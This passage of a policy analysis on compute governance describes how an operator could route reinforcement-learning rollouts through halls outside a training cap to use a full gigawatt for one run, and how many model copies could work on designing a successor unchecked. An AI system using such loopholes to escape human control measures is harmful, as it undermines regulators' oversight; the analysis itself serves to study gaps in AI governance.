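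Reinforcement learning (RL) is a harder problem for these rules. Even if the government required slow links in the 800 MW of halls outside the training limit, those halls could still produce rollouts. If rollouts took 80% of an RL run's power, the 200 MW training cluster could handle the weight updates, and the operator would be using its entire 1 GW for one training run.

This run would be legal if the law counted only weight updates as training. Even if the law also counted rollouts, a violation would be hard to prove. A minimum customer share would help only if auditors could confirm that the customers were real.

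By the earlier estimate, the same 800 MW could also run about 224,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, all working on the design of its successor. No limit on training would restrict this work. A government worried about automated research would also need something like the nine-month rule, or a cap low enough to keep the number of copies small.
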